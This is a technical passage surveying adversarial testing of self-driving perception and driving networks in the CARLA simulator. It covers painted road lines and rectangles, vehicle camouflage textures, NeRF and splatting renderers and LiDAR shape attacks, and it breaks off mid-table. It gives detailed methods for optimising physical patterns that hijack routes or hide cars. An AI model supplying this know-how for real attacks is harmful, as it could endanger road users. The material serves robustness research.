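The team also tried to make the car take another road without any infraction. They first gave the network the command for the attacker's route and recorded its steering angles, $\theta_t^{\text{target}}$. They then restored the original command and searched for lines that minimised

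$$\sum_t |\theta_t - \theta_t^{\text{target}}|.$$

At a three-way junction, this worked for five of the six possible changes of route. The success rate was 25.9% for going straight instead of right, 23.7% for going straight instead of left, 14.8% for turning right instead of going straight, and 14.3% for turning right instead of left. Only 1.4% of attempts made the car turn left instead of right, and none made it turn left instead of going straight. The network received the correct command throughout, so in the successful attempts the paint overrode that command.

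These rates are low partly because a run counted as a failed attack if the car crashed or left its lane on the way. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies route hijacking with SimLingo, a more recent vision-language-action network, in CARLA and with a small physical car. It tests whether an attacker can steer the car to a chosen destination over a long drive, whereas the 2020 experiments involved a single junction.

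### Learning a whole region of failures

A Bayesian search concentrates on the highest score, whereas *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) aims to find where all the failures lie. The name stands for semantic adversarial diagnostic attacks. They are "semantic" because a person can interpret their parameters, such as the height of the camera, and "diagnostic" because they are meant to explain failures as well as produce them. The search changes the conditions under which the network sees an ordinary scene and does not optimise a pattern.

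For a list of scene parameters $\mu$, the network or agent receives a score $Q(\mu)$, and it fails if $Q(\mu)$ is at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. The method tries to learn a probability distribution over the failing values of $\mu$:

1. The tester draws many parameter lists at random and runs each one.
2. They keep the 100 lists with the lowest scores.
3. They train a generative adversarial network on these lists. One part, the generator, proposes new lists, while the other, the discriminator, learns to tell the proposals from the 100 real ones. Training pushes the generator towards proposals that the discriminator cannot tell apart.
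4. In an optional "boosting" step, they run the generator's proposals, add them to the pool and train again.
5. They draw new lists from the finished generator, run them and count the failures.

The team tested YOLOv3, a version of the detector in the stop-sign dispute. They used the graphics program Blender to render 100 three-dimensional models from 12 classes, including cars, trucks and bicycles, in an urban scene. Eight parameters described the view, including the distance and angles of the camera and the angles of the light. The search used 20,000 images per class and counted an image as a failure if the detector's confidence in the correct class was 0.3 or lower.

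Averaged over the classes, random parameters caused failures in 45.7% of the test images, and the boosted generator in 80.5%. Running a Bayesian search for 10,000 steps and turning its last 1,000 samples into a distribution gave 56.1%. The rates varied widely by class. For bicycles, the rate rose from 13.3% with random parameters to 65.8%. For trucks, it rose from 73.8% to 100%, but random views were enough to reveal the detector's weakness there, since it already missed about three quarters of the trucks.

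In CARLA, the agent was an imitation network of the same type as in the painted-line experiments. The team varied the weather and the camera's height and pitch. Each trial covered five pairs of start and destination, and the agent failed the trial if it completed three or fewer. Random parameters caused failures in 8% of trials on straight routes, 18% on routes with one turn and 48% on longer routes. The boosted generator raised the failure rate to 100% on all three types of route. Ordinary Gaussian process regression, trained on the same 1,000 trials, also reached 100%, so the more complicated method had no visible advantage with three parameters.

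The learned distribution also showed which parameters mattered. Weather had the least effect on the driving, while small changes in the camera's height or pitch were enough to make the agent fail, so the same network could behave differently in a car with a higher windscreen. Most objects were hardest for the detector when viewed from above and in front or behind, and their colour mattered little. The team also photographed a toy car from one of the failing angles, and YOLOv3 gave it the same wrong label as the rendered car.

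A single failing scene shows only that a failure exists. The range of similar scenes that also fail indicates how likely someone is to encounter the failure by accident, how precisely an attacker would have to work, and which parameter developers should vary in training. For example, painted lines were harmful on right curves at angles spanning 25 of 180 degrees, so about one in seven randomly angled lines would be harmful, and an attacker could be several degrees off and still succeed. A line that caused a crash at 97 degrees but not at 96 or 98 would matter less, and the crash might only reflect variation between simulator runs.

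A generator can have a high failure rate among its samples without having found the whole region. If it produced the same failing scene every time, it would still score 100%. This problem is common in such networks, and Hamdi and colleagues knew of it, so they checked that the samples varied and differed from the training examples. These checks can rule out simple copying, but they cannot reveal a separate group of failures that the initial random runs missed.

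### A car texture with 768 values

Patches and textures have far more parameters than a line or a camera position. The texture of a car in CARLA has 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, or about 12.6 million colour values. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020) searched for textures that hide a car from a detector, without using the detector's weights or a differentiable renderer. To make the search smaller, they used a pattern of 16 by 16 coloured squares, which has 768 values. The program enlarges each square and repeats the pattern until it covers the car.

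The search starts with 100 random patterns and keeps the best ones. From each of five starting points, it generates 20 slightly altered versions and scores them by running the detector on images from 16 camera positions. If the best version improves on the current pattern, it becomes the new pattern, and the next alterations continue in the same direction. Otherwise, the search picks a new random direction. After a few such steps, it makes larger changes to the best patterns to avoid getting stuck near one of them. The main loop alone tests 1,600 patterns, including the initial ones, using 25,600 images.

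The team then tested the optimised mosaic from 96 camera positions, including distances of 12 and 15 metres that the search had not used. The detector, Light-Head R-CNN, found a plain black car in 91% of the images, a car with a random mosaic in 57%, and one with the optimised mosaic in 39%. Of the 52 percentage point drop, 34 points came from having any mosaic and only 18 from the search. With random textures that had smooth colour transitions, the detector still found the car in 88% of the images, so the sharp edges between the mosaic's squares seem to matter.

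### Cost and number of parameters

| Search | Parameters | Trials | One trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted lines, Bayesian optimisation | 4 | 1,000 per scenario | a drive of 20–40 seconds |
| Camera and weather in CARLA, learned distribution | 3 | 1,000 | 15 minutes of driving |
| View and light for YOLOv3, learned distribution | 8 | 20,000 per class | one image |
| Car texture, repeated small changes | 768 | at least 1,600 | 16 images |

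Search time depends mainly on whether the car has to drive. In the camera and weather experiments, 1,000 trials of 15 minutes add up to 250 hours, so Hamdi and colleagues used only three parameters there. They also left out the Bayesian comparison because its 10,000 steps would have taken 104 days. Random runs and batches of altered patterns can run in parallel, but the steps of standard Bayesian optimisation cannot simply do so, because each depends on the one before.

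Bayesian optimisation is also limited to a small number of parameters, typically fewer than 20 according to Boloor and colleagues. With more parameters, almost every candidate is far from all earlier runs, so the Gaussian process has little basis for its predictions. Four lines with six free parameters each would exceed the limit. The texture search can handle 768 values because it doesn't model the whole space and only looks for improvements near patterns that already work. It may therefore miss a much better pattern elsewhere. Differentiable image compositing approximates the renderer so that the search can use gradients, which scale better to many parameters. Researchers have compared this approach with Bayesian optimisation.

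Another option is to train a second network to imitate the simulator and detector together, and compute gradients through that network. Wu and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier method of this kind. Their imitation was accurate only for a small range of colours, and after a few steps the search was finding colours that fooled the imitation but not the detector.

### Black-box searches in 2025 and 2026

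Recent searches have moved on to newer networks and use their runs more efficiently. Some still vary very few parameters. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) searched over three: the viewing distance, width and height of a distorted road drawing that looks like a real vehicle from the approaching car's camera. They combined a coarse grid with Bayesian optimisation and scored the candidates on an older detector, YOLOv2, as a stand-in. They then tested the best drawing in CARLA on four detectors not used in the search.

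Between three and nine metres, the average success rate was 71% for Faster R-CNN, 54% for SSD, 52% for YOLOv5 and 27% for RetinaNet. Rain reduced the 71% rate to 56%. Reporting results by distance, weather and detector is more informative than reporting a single success rate, and the stand-in lets a tester search without querying the final detector. A useful comparison would be with a drawing of arbitrary dimensions, since a detector might report a vehicle in any convincing picture of one.

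For patches with many pixels, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from scores alone. The tester adds $n$ small random changes $u_i$ to a patch $\delta$, scores each version, and computes

$$g \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\delta + \sigma u_i)\,u_i,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. Changes that raise the score receive more weight, so $g$ points roughly in the direction of greater damage. The estimate becomes noisier as the number of pixels grows, and the tester pays for that with more runs. The study applies the method to driving systems that combine vision and language, in closed-loop CARLA tests with a pedestrian at a crossing and with steering on a motorway.

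*ReasonBreak* (2026) alters the text input of a vision-language-action network rather than the scene. In open-loop tests, it tries many alterations to estimate the upper bound on how far a search can push the network. In closed-loop tests, which show what happens during a drive, it applies one random alteration per step, because an attacker would not have time for many queries between two frames. The search for a painted pattern finishes before the car sets off, so a closed-loop test of painted patterns can use the worst one found.

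The largest reported reduction in computing time comes from a search over the manoeuvres of another car. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) replaces the driving network with a faster stand-in during the search and renders only the scenes that remain afterwards. For fifty scenes, the search took about 30 GPU-hours and the rendering 70, compared with an estimated 4,300 for a gradient-free search with the real network. This reduction would not carry over directly to patches, which affect the network only through the rendered image.

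The same work found that optimising for a single attack tends to find the same failure repeatedly. It therefore uses MAP-Elites, a search that sorts attacks into cells by type and keeps the best one in each cell. *D4+* (2025), which also concerns manoeuvres, looks for variety after the search by grouping the successful attacks. Its largest group shared a sequence of hard braking, acceleration and braking again. Both techniques would also work for patches, which could be sorted or grouped by, for example, their position and the distance at which the network fails.

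## Searching with gradients through an approximate renderer

A black-box search gets a single score from each simulator run. A gradient also shows how that score would change if each parameter of the pattern moved slightly, which makes it feasible to search over thousands or millions of parameters. Let $\delta$ be the pattern, $I = R(\delta)$ the rendered image, $y = f(I)$ the network's output and $L(y)$ a loss that is low when the network fails. By the chain rule,

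$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial \delta}.$$

The tester chooses $L$, so the first factor is easy to compute. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, computes the second from the network's weights, so the search is white-box. The third factor is how each pixel changes with the pattern. CARLA cannot supply it for textures, as *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) points out, so testers replace $R$ with a stand-in renderer that has gradients. The search then optimises the pattern for the stand-in's images, and the tester has to check that the pattern still works in images from the simulator.

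### Altering the camera frame

If the tester alters the camera frame directly, the pixels are the parameters and no renderer is needed. Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial Driving* with an end-to-end network designed by NVIDIA. The network turns a front-camera image of 160 by 320 pixels into a steering value, normally between −1 (left) and 1 (right). They trained it on recordings of human driving in a Udacity simulator.

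To push the car to the right, they moved every pixel value by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the steering value:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x y).$$

They reversed the sign to push it to the left. They didn't need to know the correct steering angle because they took the network's output on the unaltered frame as correct.

This attack needs a new gradient for every frame. The team also computed a universal alteration that stays the same for all frames. Their program goes through a recorded drive frame by frame. Whenever the altered frame does not yet make the network steer in the chosen direction, the program finds a small change that does, adds part of it to the universal alteration, and trims the result to the limit $\epsilon$.

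The table gives the mean absolute change in the steering value over 800 attacks, with $\epsilon$ on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| $\epsilon$ | Random noise | Universal alteration | New alteration per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.111 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.129 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.113 | 1.490 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.128 | 2.447 |

At $\epsilon = 1$, the frame-specific alteration has about 240 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. Much of this ratio comes from the number of colour values in the image, which is 153,600. If each value has a similar small influence on the steering, changes chosen to push the steering the same way add up, while random changes mostly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of values, about 390 here. A ratio in the hundreds is therefore easy to reach, and the absolute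 steering change is more informative.

The universal attack stops improving around $\epsilon = 2$. The team explains that a stronger version raises the output for some frames but lowers it for others. In closed-loop runs, the frame-specific attack drove the car off the road within seconds, while the universal attack mainly made sharp corners difficult.

These results apply to an attacker who has broken into the camera feed. Even the universal alteration stays in the same place in the image, unlike a pattern on a road or sign.

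### Projecting a flat pattern into recorded frames

For a pattern on a flat surface, the missing factor follows from the geometry of the camera. The tester drives past the unaltered surface, saves the frames, and has a program paint the pattern into them. The program has to know which point of the pattern each pixel shows. For a plane, a $3 \times 3$ matrix $H$, called a homography, gives the answer. A pixel at $(u, v)$ shows the pattern's point $G(u,v)$, where

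$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1\\ a_2\\ a_3\end{pmatrix} = H\begin{pmatrix} u\\ v\\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G(u,v) = \left(\frac{a_1}{a_3}, \frac{a_2}{a_3}\right).$$

Dividing by $a_3$ produces perspective, so distant parts of the pattern look smaller. $H$ differs from frame to frame. The tester can compute it from the camera's position and lens settings, or estimate it from at least four points whose positions are known both in the image and on the surface.

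To make one pattern work across many frames, testers use expectation over transformation, Athalye's method from the stop-sign dispute, and average the loss over viewing conditions $c$ such as distance, angle and light. With two common extra terms, the full objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{C}}\big[L(f(\hat{R}(\delta, c)))\big] + \beta\,\text{TV}(\delta) + \gamma\,\text{NPS}(\delta),$$

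where $\hat{R}$ is the stand-in renderer, $\mathcal{C}$ is the distribution of viewing conditions, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The computer cannot average over every condition, so at each step it samples a few, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern slightly.

The total variation $\text{TV}$ penalises differences between neighbouring points of the pattern:

$$\text{TV}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} |\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i+1,j}| + |\delta_{i,j} - \delta_{i,j+1}|.$$

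This favours larger patches of colour. Fine detail is of little use on a road, because from far away one camera pixel covers many points of the pattern and mixes their colours. The non-printability score $\text{NPS}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In one form, it adds up each point's distance to the nearest colour in a printable set $P$:

$$\text{NPS}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \min_{p \in P} |p - \delta_{i,j}|.$$

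Both terms affect the measured sensitivity. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) report this for car textures in *RAUCA*, using average precision (AP), which combines missed and false detections into a score from 0 to 100. A lower AP means the detector finds the car less reliably. AP was 34.3 without smoothing, 30.4 with a little, and 34.1 with three times that amount. A little smoothing made the attack stronger, probably because it removed detail that worked only in the images used for the search.

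*ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the printable colours with the main colours of the background, so that the car would blend in. AP was 20.2 with smoothing alone and 28.2 when the background-colour term was added. Leaving out that term therefore gives the strongest pattern. A pattern meant for printing still needs some limit on colour, which will probably make the network look less sensitive.

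Averaging has a weakness too, because a pattern can do well on average and still fail from some directions. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, found that the textures from three earlier methods failed in similar views. They therefore divide the viewing conditions into bins and keep a running difficulty score $s_i$ for each, based on recent losses. The search samples bin $i$ with probability

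$$P(c_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates it on the hardest views. In their ablation, this lowered the average AP from 9.7 to 6.8. For a driving test, the distribution $\mathcal{C}$ should resemble the views on a real approach, because otherwise the search spends much of its effort on angles that no car's camera would have.

### Painted rectangles in CARLA

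Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), some of whom also worked on the painted-line experiments, applied this approach to the same kind of problem in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*. They replaced the fixed-length black lines with up to five coloured rectangles on the road. Each rectangle has seven parameters: width, length, sideways position, rotation and three colour values. They again tested CARLA's imitation network.

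For one rectangle of colour $x$, their program computes each pixel $n$ of the altered frame as

$$I(n) = \big(1 - M(G(n))\big)\,\tilde{I}(n) + M(G(n))\,(Cx + b).$$

Here $\tilde{I}$ is the clean frame. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the rectangle, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along its edge. The matrix $C$ and vector $b$ convert the paint's colour into its colour in the camera image. With several rectangles, later ones cover earlier ones.

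The pipeline has four steps:

1. The team records three drives through the clean scene.
2. For each drive, they run the simulator another twelve times with five coloured dots on the road. This gives 60 matching points per frame, from which they estimate the homography.
3. They paint the whole canvas in 22 different colours, one per run, and fit $C$ and $b$. Together with the first two steps, this makes 61 simulator runs.
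4. They optimise the rectangles without the simulator, from four random starting points with 250 steps each.

The colour gradient follows directly from the formula for $I(n)$, but the shape gradient has to be approximated because most pixels are fully inside or outside a rectangle and do not change when it moves slightly. The program renders each frame twice, once with a shape parameter slightly decreased and once with it slightly increased, and uses the difference between the two images as an approximate derivative.

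The recorded frames show the camera's view on a normal drive, but if the pattern works, the car leaves that path. The camera then views the rectangles from different positions, and the car may steer back. The team therefore recorded one drive with the network's normal steering, one with random nudges to the left and one with random nudges to the right. They searched separately for a pattern that steers the car left, using the normal and left-nudged drives, and for one that steers it right. In each case the program maximised the sum of steering changes in the chosen direction, and the team kept the better of the two patterns.

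With five rectangles, using three recorded drives instead of one raised the mean infraction penalty from 4.17 to 6.65 points, where leaving the lane adds 2 points and hitting a vehicle adds 6. The average deviation from the normal path only rose from 1.23 to 1.33. Using five or seven drives brought no consistent further gain.

The team compared their method with Bayesian optimisation in 40 driving scenarios. All final scores come from full CARLA runs, so they include any loss caused by the approximation. The team averaged infractions over ten runs per scenario with random traffic.

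| Pattern | Parameters | Deviation, Bayesian | Deviation, gradient | Infractions, Bayesian | Infractions, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 black rectangle | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| 1 rectangle | 7 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| 2 rectangles | 14 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| 3 rectangles | 21 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| 4 rectangles | 28 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 3.79 | 6.35 |
| 5 rectangles | 35 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

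Gradient search and Bayesian optimisation perform similarly with one rectangle. On deviation, gradient search did at least as well in only 45% to 53% of one-rectangle scenarios, although the paper claims more than 70% in all settings. The gap between the methods grows with more rectangles. A tester could stack five rectangles to reproduce any single one, so the worst five-rectangle pattern must be at least as damaging as the worst single rectangle. Bayesian optimisation found no five-rectangle patterns that were clearly more damaging, which shows that the search was failing, not that the network was robust to complex patterns. Bayesian optimisation also took 7 to 25 hours per scenario, compared with at most 2.5 hours for gradient search.

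The comparison may be unfair to Bayesian optimisation because both methods used a score that adds up signed steering changes, much like the steering sum that missed most failures on the straight road in the painted-line experiments. Bayesian optimisation also did worst on straight roads here, with a penalty of 1.69 for five rectangles compared with 4.86 for the gradient search, so a better score might have narrowed the gap.

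The team calibrated the colour conversion at clear noon, and it is valid only in that light. When they tested the five-rectangle patterns in other conditions, the penalty fell from 6.65 to 5.87 under clouds, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. Calibrating in several kinds of weather would let the search average over them, but would require more simulator runs.

### Textures that wrap a whole vehicle

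A car's body is curved, so one homography can't describe it. A mesh renderer represents the body as thousands of small triangles and uses a texture map to assign each one a piece of a flat image. For every camera pixel, it finds the visible triangle and looks up the colour. The gradient with respect to the texture follows from that lookup.

*CAMOU* (Zhang et al., 2019), the first of these camouflage methods, replaced the renderer with a network trained to imitate rendering and detection together. *FCA* (2021) used a differentiable mesh renderer to optimise a texture for the car's entire body. It renders the car with the same camera settings as a simulator image, then pastes the result over the car in that image, so only the background comes from the simulator.

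Suryanto and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by scoring several textures on the stand-in's images and then on a car in CARLA. The values are the AP of YOLOv3, the detector for which the textures were optimised.

| Texture | Stand-in renderer | AP in the stand-in's images | AP in CARLA's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted car | none | – | 99.6 |
| DAS (2021) | mesh | 88.6 | 96.1 |
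| FCA (2021) | mesh | 52.1 | 92.3 |
| DTA (2022) | trained network | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | trained network | 1.3 | 7.3 |

In its own images, FCA seems to halve the detector's performance, but in CARLA the detector finds the car almost as well as before. Suryanto and colleagues attribute the difference to reflections on the metallic paint, which hide much of the texture and which the mesh renderer does not model. DAS also covers only part of the car.

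In a larger test with more camera positions, YOLOv3's AP was 76.9 with FCA's texture, 70.0 with a random texture, and 58.0 with the 2020 mosaic, which a black-box search had found using CARLA's own images. Here, searching without gradients on an accurate renderer worked better than searching with gradients on an inaccurate one. A tester who had tried only FCA would have concluded that YOLOv3 was hardly sensitive to car textures, although ACTIVE lowered its AP to 19.5 in the same test.

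DTA and ACTIVE both train a network that takes a texture and a simulator image of a car, and predicts how CARLA would render the car with that texture, including shadows and reflections. The two differ mainly in how they place the pattern on the body. DTA uses a simple projection, which is inaccurate on curved parts. ACTIVE projects the pattern from three directions and blends the results according to which way the surface faces. Its pattern doesn't depend on one car's texture map, so the same design can go on different vehicles.

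Zhou and colleagues combined a mesh renderer, which places the texture precisely, with a network that adds the light and weather. They trained this network on 69,120 CARLA images in 16 weather conditions. When they optimised textures with the mesh renderer alone, AP was 60 with one kind of weather and 64 with all 16. When they added the lighting network, AP was 42 with one kind and 30 with all 16. More varied weather therefore helped the attack only when the renderer could show its effect on the car. Without the lighting network, a brightly lit car appeared in front of a dark or foggy background, and the search adapted the texture to images that CARLA would never produce.

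Their follow-up, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), optimises the car's texture map end to end. *CNCA* (2024) also pairs a mesh renderer with a network that adds environmental effects, and aims for natural-looking textures.

Zhou and colleagues also stuck printed textures on 1:12 model cars. The AP was 19.5 with their own texture and 77.0 for the unpainted model. Most textures worked better on the models than in CARLA, and the team thinks this is because they chose camera positions that favour the attack. A low AP on a model car is therefore not evidence that the renderer was accurate.

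### Gaussian splatting

Recent methods fit the renderer to photographs. Gaussian splatting represents an object as many soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. Fitting adjusts these values until the rendered views match the photos. Rendering is fast and differentiable, so the tester can then optimise the blobs' colours against a detector. Lou and colleagues introduced this approach to car camouflage with PGA in 2025 and extended it with R-PGA in 2026.

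In the standard version, each blob's colour depends on the viewing direction, to reproduce highlights. The optimiser can therefore give the car one pattern from the left and a different one from the right, which ordinary paint can't do. To prevent this, R-PGA separates a surface's own colour from its roughness, its metallic shine and the surrounding light, and changes only the surface colour. An image-translation network adjusts the background to match the new lighting.

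Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately exploit the same property in *ComplicitSplat*, tampering with a splatting scene so that harmful content appears on an object only from chosen viewpoints. They attack the reconstructed scene, so their results reveal little about a detector's sensitivity to a printed pattern.

In CARLA, Lou and colleagues optimised R-PGA against YOLOv3 and tested it on six detectors. The mean AP was 61.3 for an unpainted car, 6.8 with R-PGA, 15.7 with PGA and 23.8 with ACTIVE. R-PGA had much less effect on two newer and larger vision models, reducing the AP of DINO from 89.9 to 74.2 and that of GLIP from 93.9 to 67.5. A pattern optimised directly against either model might reduce its AP further, so these results don't establish how robust the models are.

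These averages are a limited guide to driving because the test set gives equal weight to ten vertical angles from level to straight down, while a car's camera sees other vehicles from nearly level. The team photographed a 1:24 model car only from 30 and 60 degrees above, at distances equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-sized car.

The ranking of the methods also changed between the simulator and the model car. Against YOLOv3 in CARLA, two 2025 methods, GCAC and GRAC, lowered AP to 12.1 and 15.2, compared with 19.3 for ACTIVE. On the model car, ACTIVE did better than both, with an AP of 32.8 compared with 56.2 for GCAC and 62.7 for GRAC. R-PGA was still the strongest at 28.4, but its lead over ACTIVE was only 4.4 points. A difference of a few points of AP in CARLA is therefore weak evidence of which of two textures will work better when printed.

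### Neural rendering of whole objects

All the car textures above attack a detector on single images. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) used neural radiance fields (NeRFs) to optimise objects to disturb a whole drive. A NeRF is a learned function that gives the density and colour at every point in space. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it, weighted by density and by how much light gets through. This sum is smooth, so it has gradients.

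They fitted one NeRF to 1,800 images of a CARLA junction, and separate NeRFs to a small car and a fire hydrant. They then placed two copies of the car and three of the hydrant in the junction and searched for harmful colours and positions. The hydrant's NeRF alone has about five million colour parameters.

The search simulates the drive inside the NeRF. If $x_t$ is the car's state at time $t$ and $\theta$ describes the objects, then

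$$o_t = h(x_t, \theta), \qquad u_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f_c(x_t, u_t),$$

where $h$ renders the camera image $o_t$, the driving network $\pi$ outputs the steering $u_t$, and $f_c$ is a simple model of how the car moves. The loss is the negative sum of the car's distances from the road centre. An early steering error affects all later positions, and the gradient includes this effect. Yang and colleagues could only approximate it with nudged drives.

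Storing every intermediate value of a long drive would exhaust the computer's memory, so the team used the adjoint method, which works backwards through the drive and recomputes the values it needs. They also left out the part of the gradient that describes how a small change in the camera's position alters the next image, because including it made the loss too jagged to optimise.

After 50 steps, they put the objects into CARLA without further changes. The table shows the summed distance from the road centre. The random patterns are the best of 50 draws.

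| Route | No attack, CARLA | Optimised, NeRF | Optimised, CARLA | Random, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| Right | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 |
| Left | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 |

The optimised objects still work in CARLA, and much better than random ones, but their effect is weaker than in the NeRF. The increase over the drive without an attack is only 45% as large on the straight route, 28% on the right turn and 30% on the left turn. The team attributes this drop to visual flaws in the NeRF.

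Transfer from the NeRF to CARLA might be worse for a network that a tester cannot retrain. The team trained its driving network on 120,000 CARLA images and 60,000 NeRF images so that it wouldn't fail just because the NeRF looks slightly different from CARLA. A finished network has usually never seen NeRF images, so a search might exploit its trouble with those images rather than a weakness that exists in CARLA.

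The physical test used a small remote-controlled car on a square indoor track. The team filmed the room with an iPhone, fitted a NeRF to 2,161 images, and optimised a flat square pattern for one corner. Because the result was sensitive to the car's position, they averaged over several starting positions. In the first version, a program replaced a green screen in the live camera feed with the pattern. The summed deviation rose from 48 without an attack to 248 on average. In the second version, a monitor beside the track displayed the pattern. The mean deviation was 76 over five attacks, with a standard deviation of 48, compared with 47 for random patterns.

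Only the monitor version shows the camera a real object. Some of its patterns made the car leave the track, but the effect was much smaller and less reliable than in the green-screen version. The team suspects that the monitor changed the pattern's colours. A NeRF of the room does not model how a particular screen or ink reproduces colour, so the search cannot compensate for such changes.

The team also retrained its CARLA network with images of the attacks. The old patterns then had almost no effect, with deviations of 1,250, 1,307 and 1,419 on the three routes. The team next trained the network further on these objects in random positions and searched again over colours and positions. They found new attacks on both turns, and the deviation on the right turn rose from 1,648 to 2,707. A retrained network that withstands the old patterns may still be sensitive to new ones, so the tester has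 to repeat the search after each retraining.

### Object shapes for LiDAR

A LiDAR measures distance and mostly ignores colour, so an attacker has to change an object's shape. The tester represents the object as a mesh and optimises the positions of its corners. Suppose a laser ray starts at $o$ in direction $d$, where $d$ has length 1, and hits a triangle with corner $v$ and normal vector $n$. The measured distance is

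$$r = \frac{(v - o)\cdot n}{d \cdot n},$$

and the detector receives the point $o + r\,d$. This formula has a gradient with respect to the corners, so the chain rule runs from the detector's output through the points to the shape. The simulator also has to delete any recorded points behind the object, since the rays no longer reach them.

The approximation fails at the object's edges. If a ray misses by a millimetre, its gradient is zero, even though a tiny shift of the object would add a new point. This error matters because an object may get few points. With rays 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points on an object 20 metres away are about 7 centimetres apart, so a box half a metre wide gets about seven points per scan line. Bumps narrower than the gap between rays may be missed and affect the detector only at certain distances. Expectation over transformation helps here too, by averaging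 over the object's distance and rotation.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) and Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) inserted such meshes into recorded LiDAR data, including on car roofs. Tu, Li and colleagues (2022) added a texture to attack camera-based detectors as well. The shape affects both the LiDAR points and the camera image, while the texture affects only the image. The search has to render the points and the image from the same object in the same position, because otherwise it could find a combination that no physical object would produce.

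Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues criticise these inserted objects for their coarse, nondescript shapes. The distance formula is another source of error, because it holds only if every ray returns a clean measurement. Real LiDAR rays can fail to return from dark, shiny or steeply angled surfaces, and a shape search can easily produce steep angles.

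## Testing perception networks on rendered images

Once a search has produced a pattern, the tester can put it into the simulator, save a set of images and run a perception network on them in an open-loop test. The simulator stores which object each pixel belongs to and how far away that object is, so nobody has to label the images by hand. It can also rebuild a scene with the same cars, pedestrians and light and change only the pattern, which is impractical on a real street because the traffic moves while someone swaps the poster.

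In *Demo*, Lan, Choong and colleagues (2024) present CARLA-A3, a toolkit that automates the procedure for traffic signs. Its five modules set the weather and surroundings, generate an adversarial pattern, put it on the sign, run the detector and compute the scores. In one demonstration, the team repeated a scene with patches from four attack methods. In another, they kept the same scene and showed the detector clean and altered stop signs in different weather. The one-page paper gives no error rates, so it is useful mainly as a template.

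### How CARLA-GeAR builds its datasets

*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset generator and finished datasets for four tasks: semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel; object detection in a single image; 3D object detection from a stereo pair; and depth estimation from a single image.

The patches hang on roadside billboards or on the back of a truck. There are nine billboard situations, three of which use two billboards at once, and one truck situation. A billboard patch measures 3.7 by 7.4 metres and has 150 by 300 pixels, so each of its pixels is about 2.5 centimetres wide. For every image, the program puts the camera car at a random position within set limits and adds random traffic. It builds each dataset in four steps:

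1. It saves 100 training images and 50 validation images of the surface without a patch, along with the positions of the camera and the surface.
2. It projects a pattern into these images and optimises it against one network, using that network's weights.
3. It puts the finished patch on the surface in CARLA, and the simulator renders it like any other object.
4. It saves three test sets of 50 images, one with the optimised patch, one with a random patch and one with no patch.

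All three test sets share a random seed, so corresponding images differ only in the patch. Because CARLA renders the final images, an inaccurate projection in step 2 can weaken the attack but cannot inflate the score.

Segmentation and depth labels come directly from special CARLA cameras. Bounding boxes take more work, because CARLA lists every object in the town and the program has to estimate which ones the camera can see. The labels follow the formats of photographic datasets such as Cityscapes and COCO, so testers can reuse existing evaluation code. Generating 50 images takes about eight minutes.

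The team also tested five weather settings at three billboards, with the sun behind, beside and in front of the camera. At sunset the networks did slightly worse even with a random patch, but the effect of the optimised patch hardly changed, so the team ran the main tests at clear noon. They left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained for them, so the result applies only to mild weather.

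### Seven networks and two defences

The team tested seven networks and two defences against patches. Z-Mask looks for unusually strong activations in the network and masks the part of the image that causes them. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) blurs areas with a lot of fine detail, because patches tend to contain it.

The table averages the detailed results in *CARLA-GeAR* (2022), the first version of the paper, over the ten situations. The segmentation score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels shared by the prediction and the label by the number covered by either, then averages over the classes. The detection score is average precision. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The depth score is the root mean square error in metres, so higher values are worse.

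| Network | Task | No patch | Change with patch | Patch and Z-Mask | Patch and LGS |
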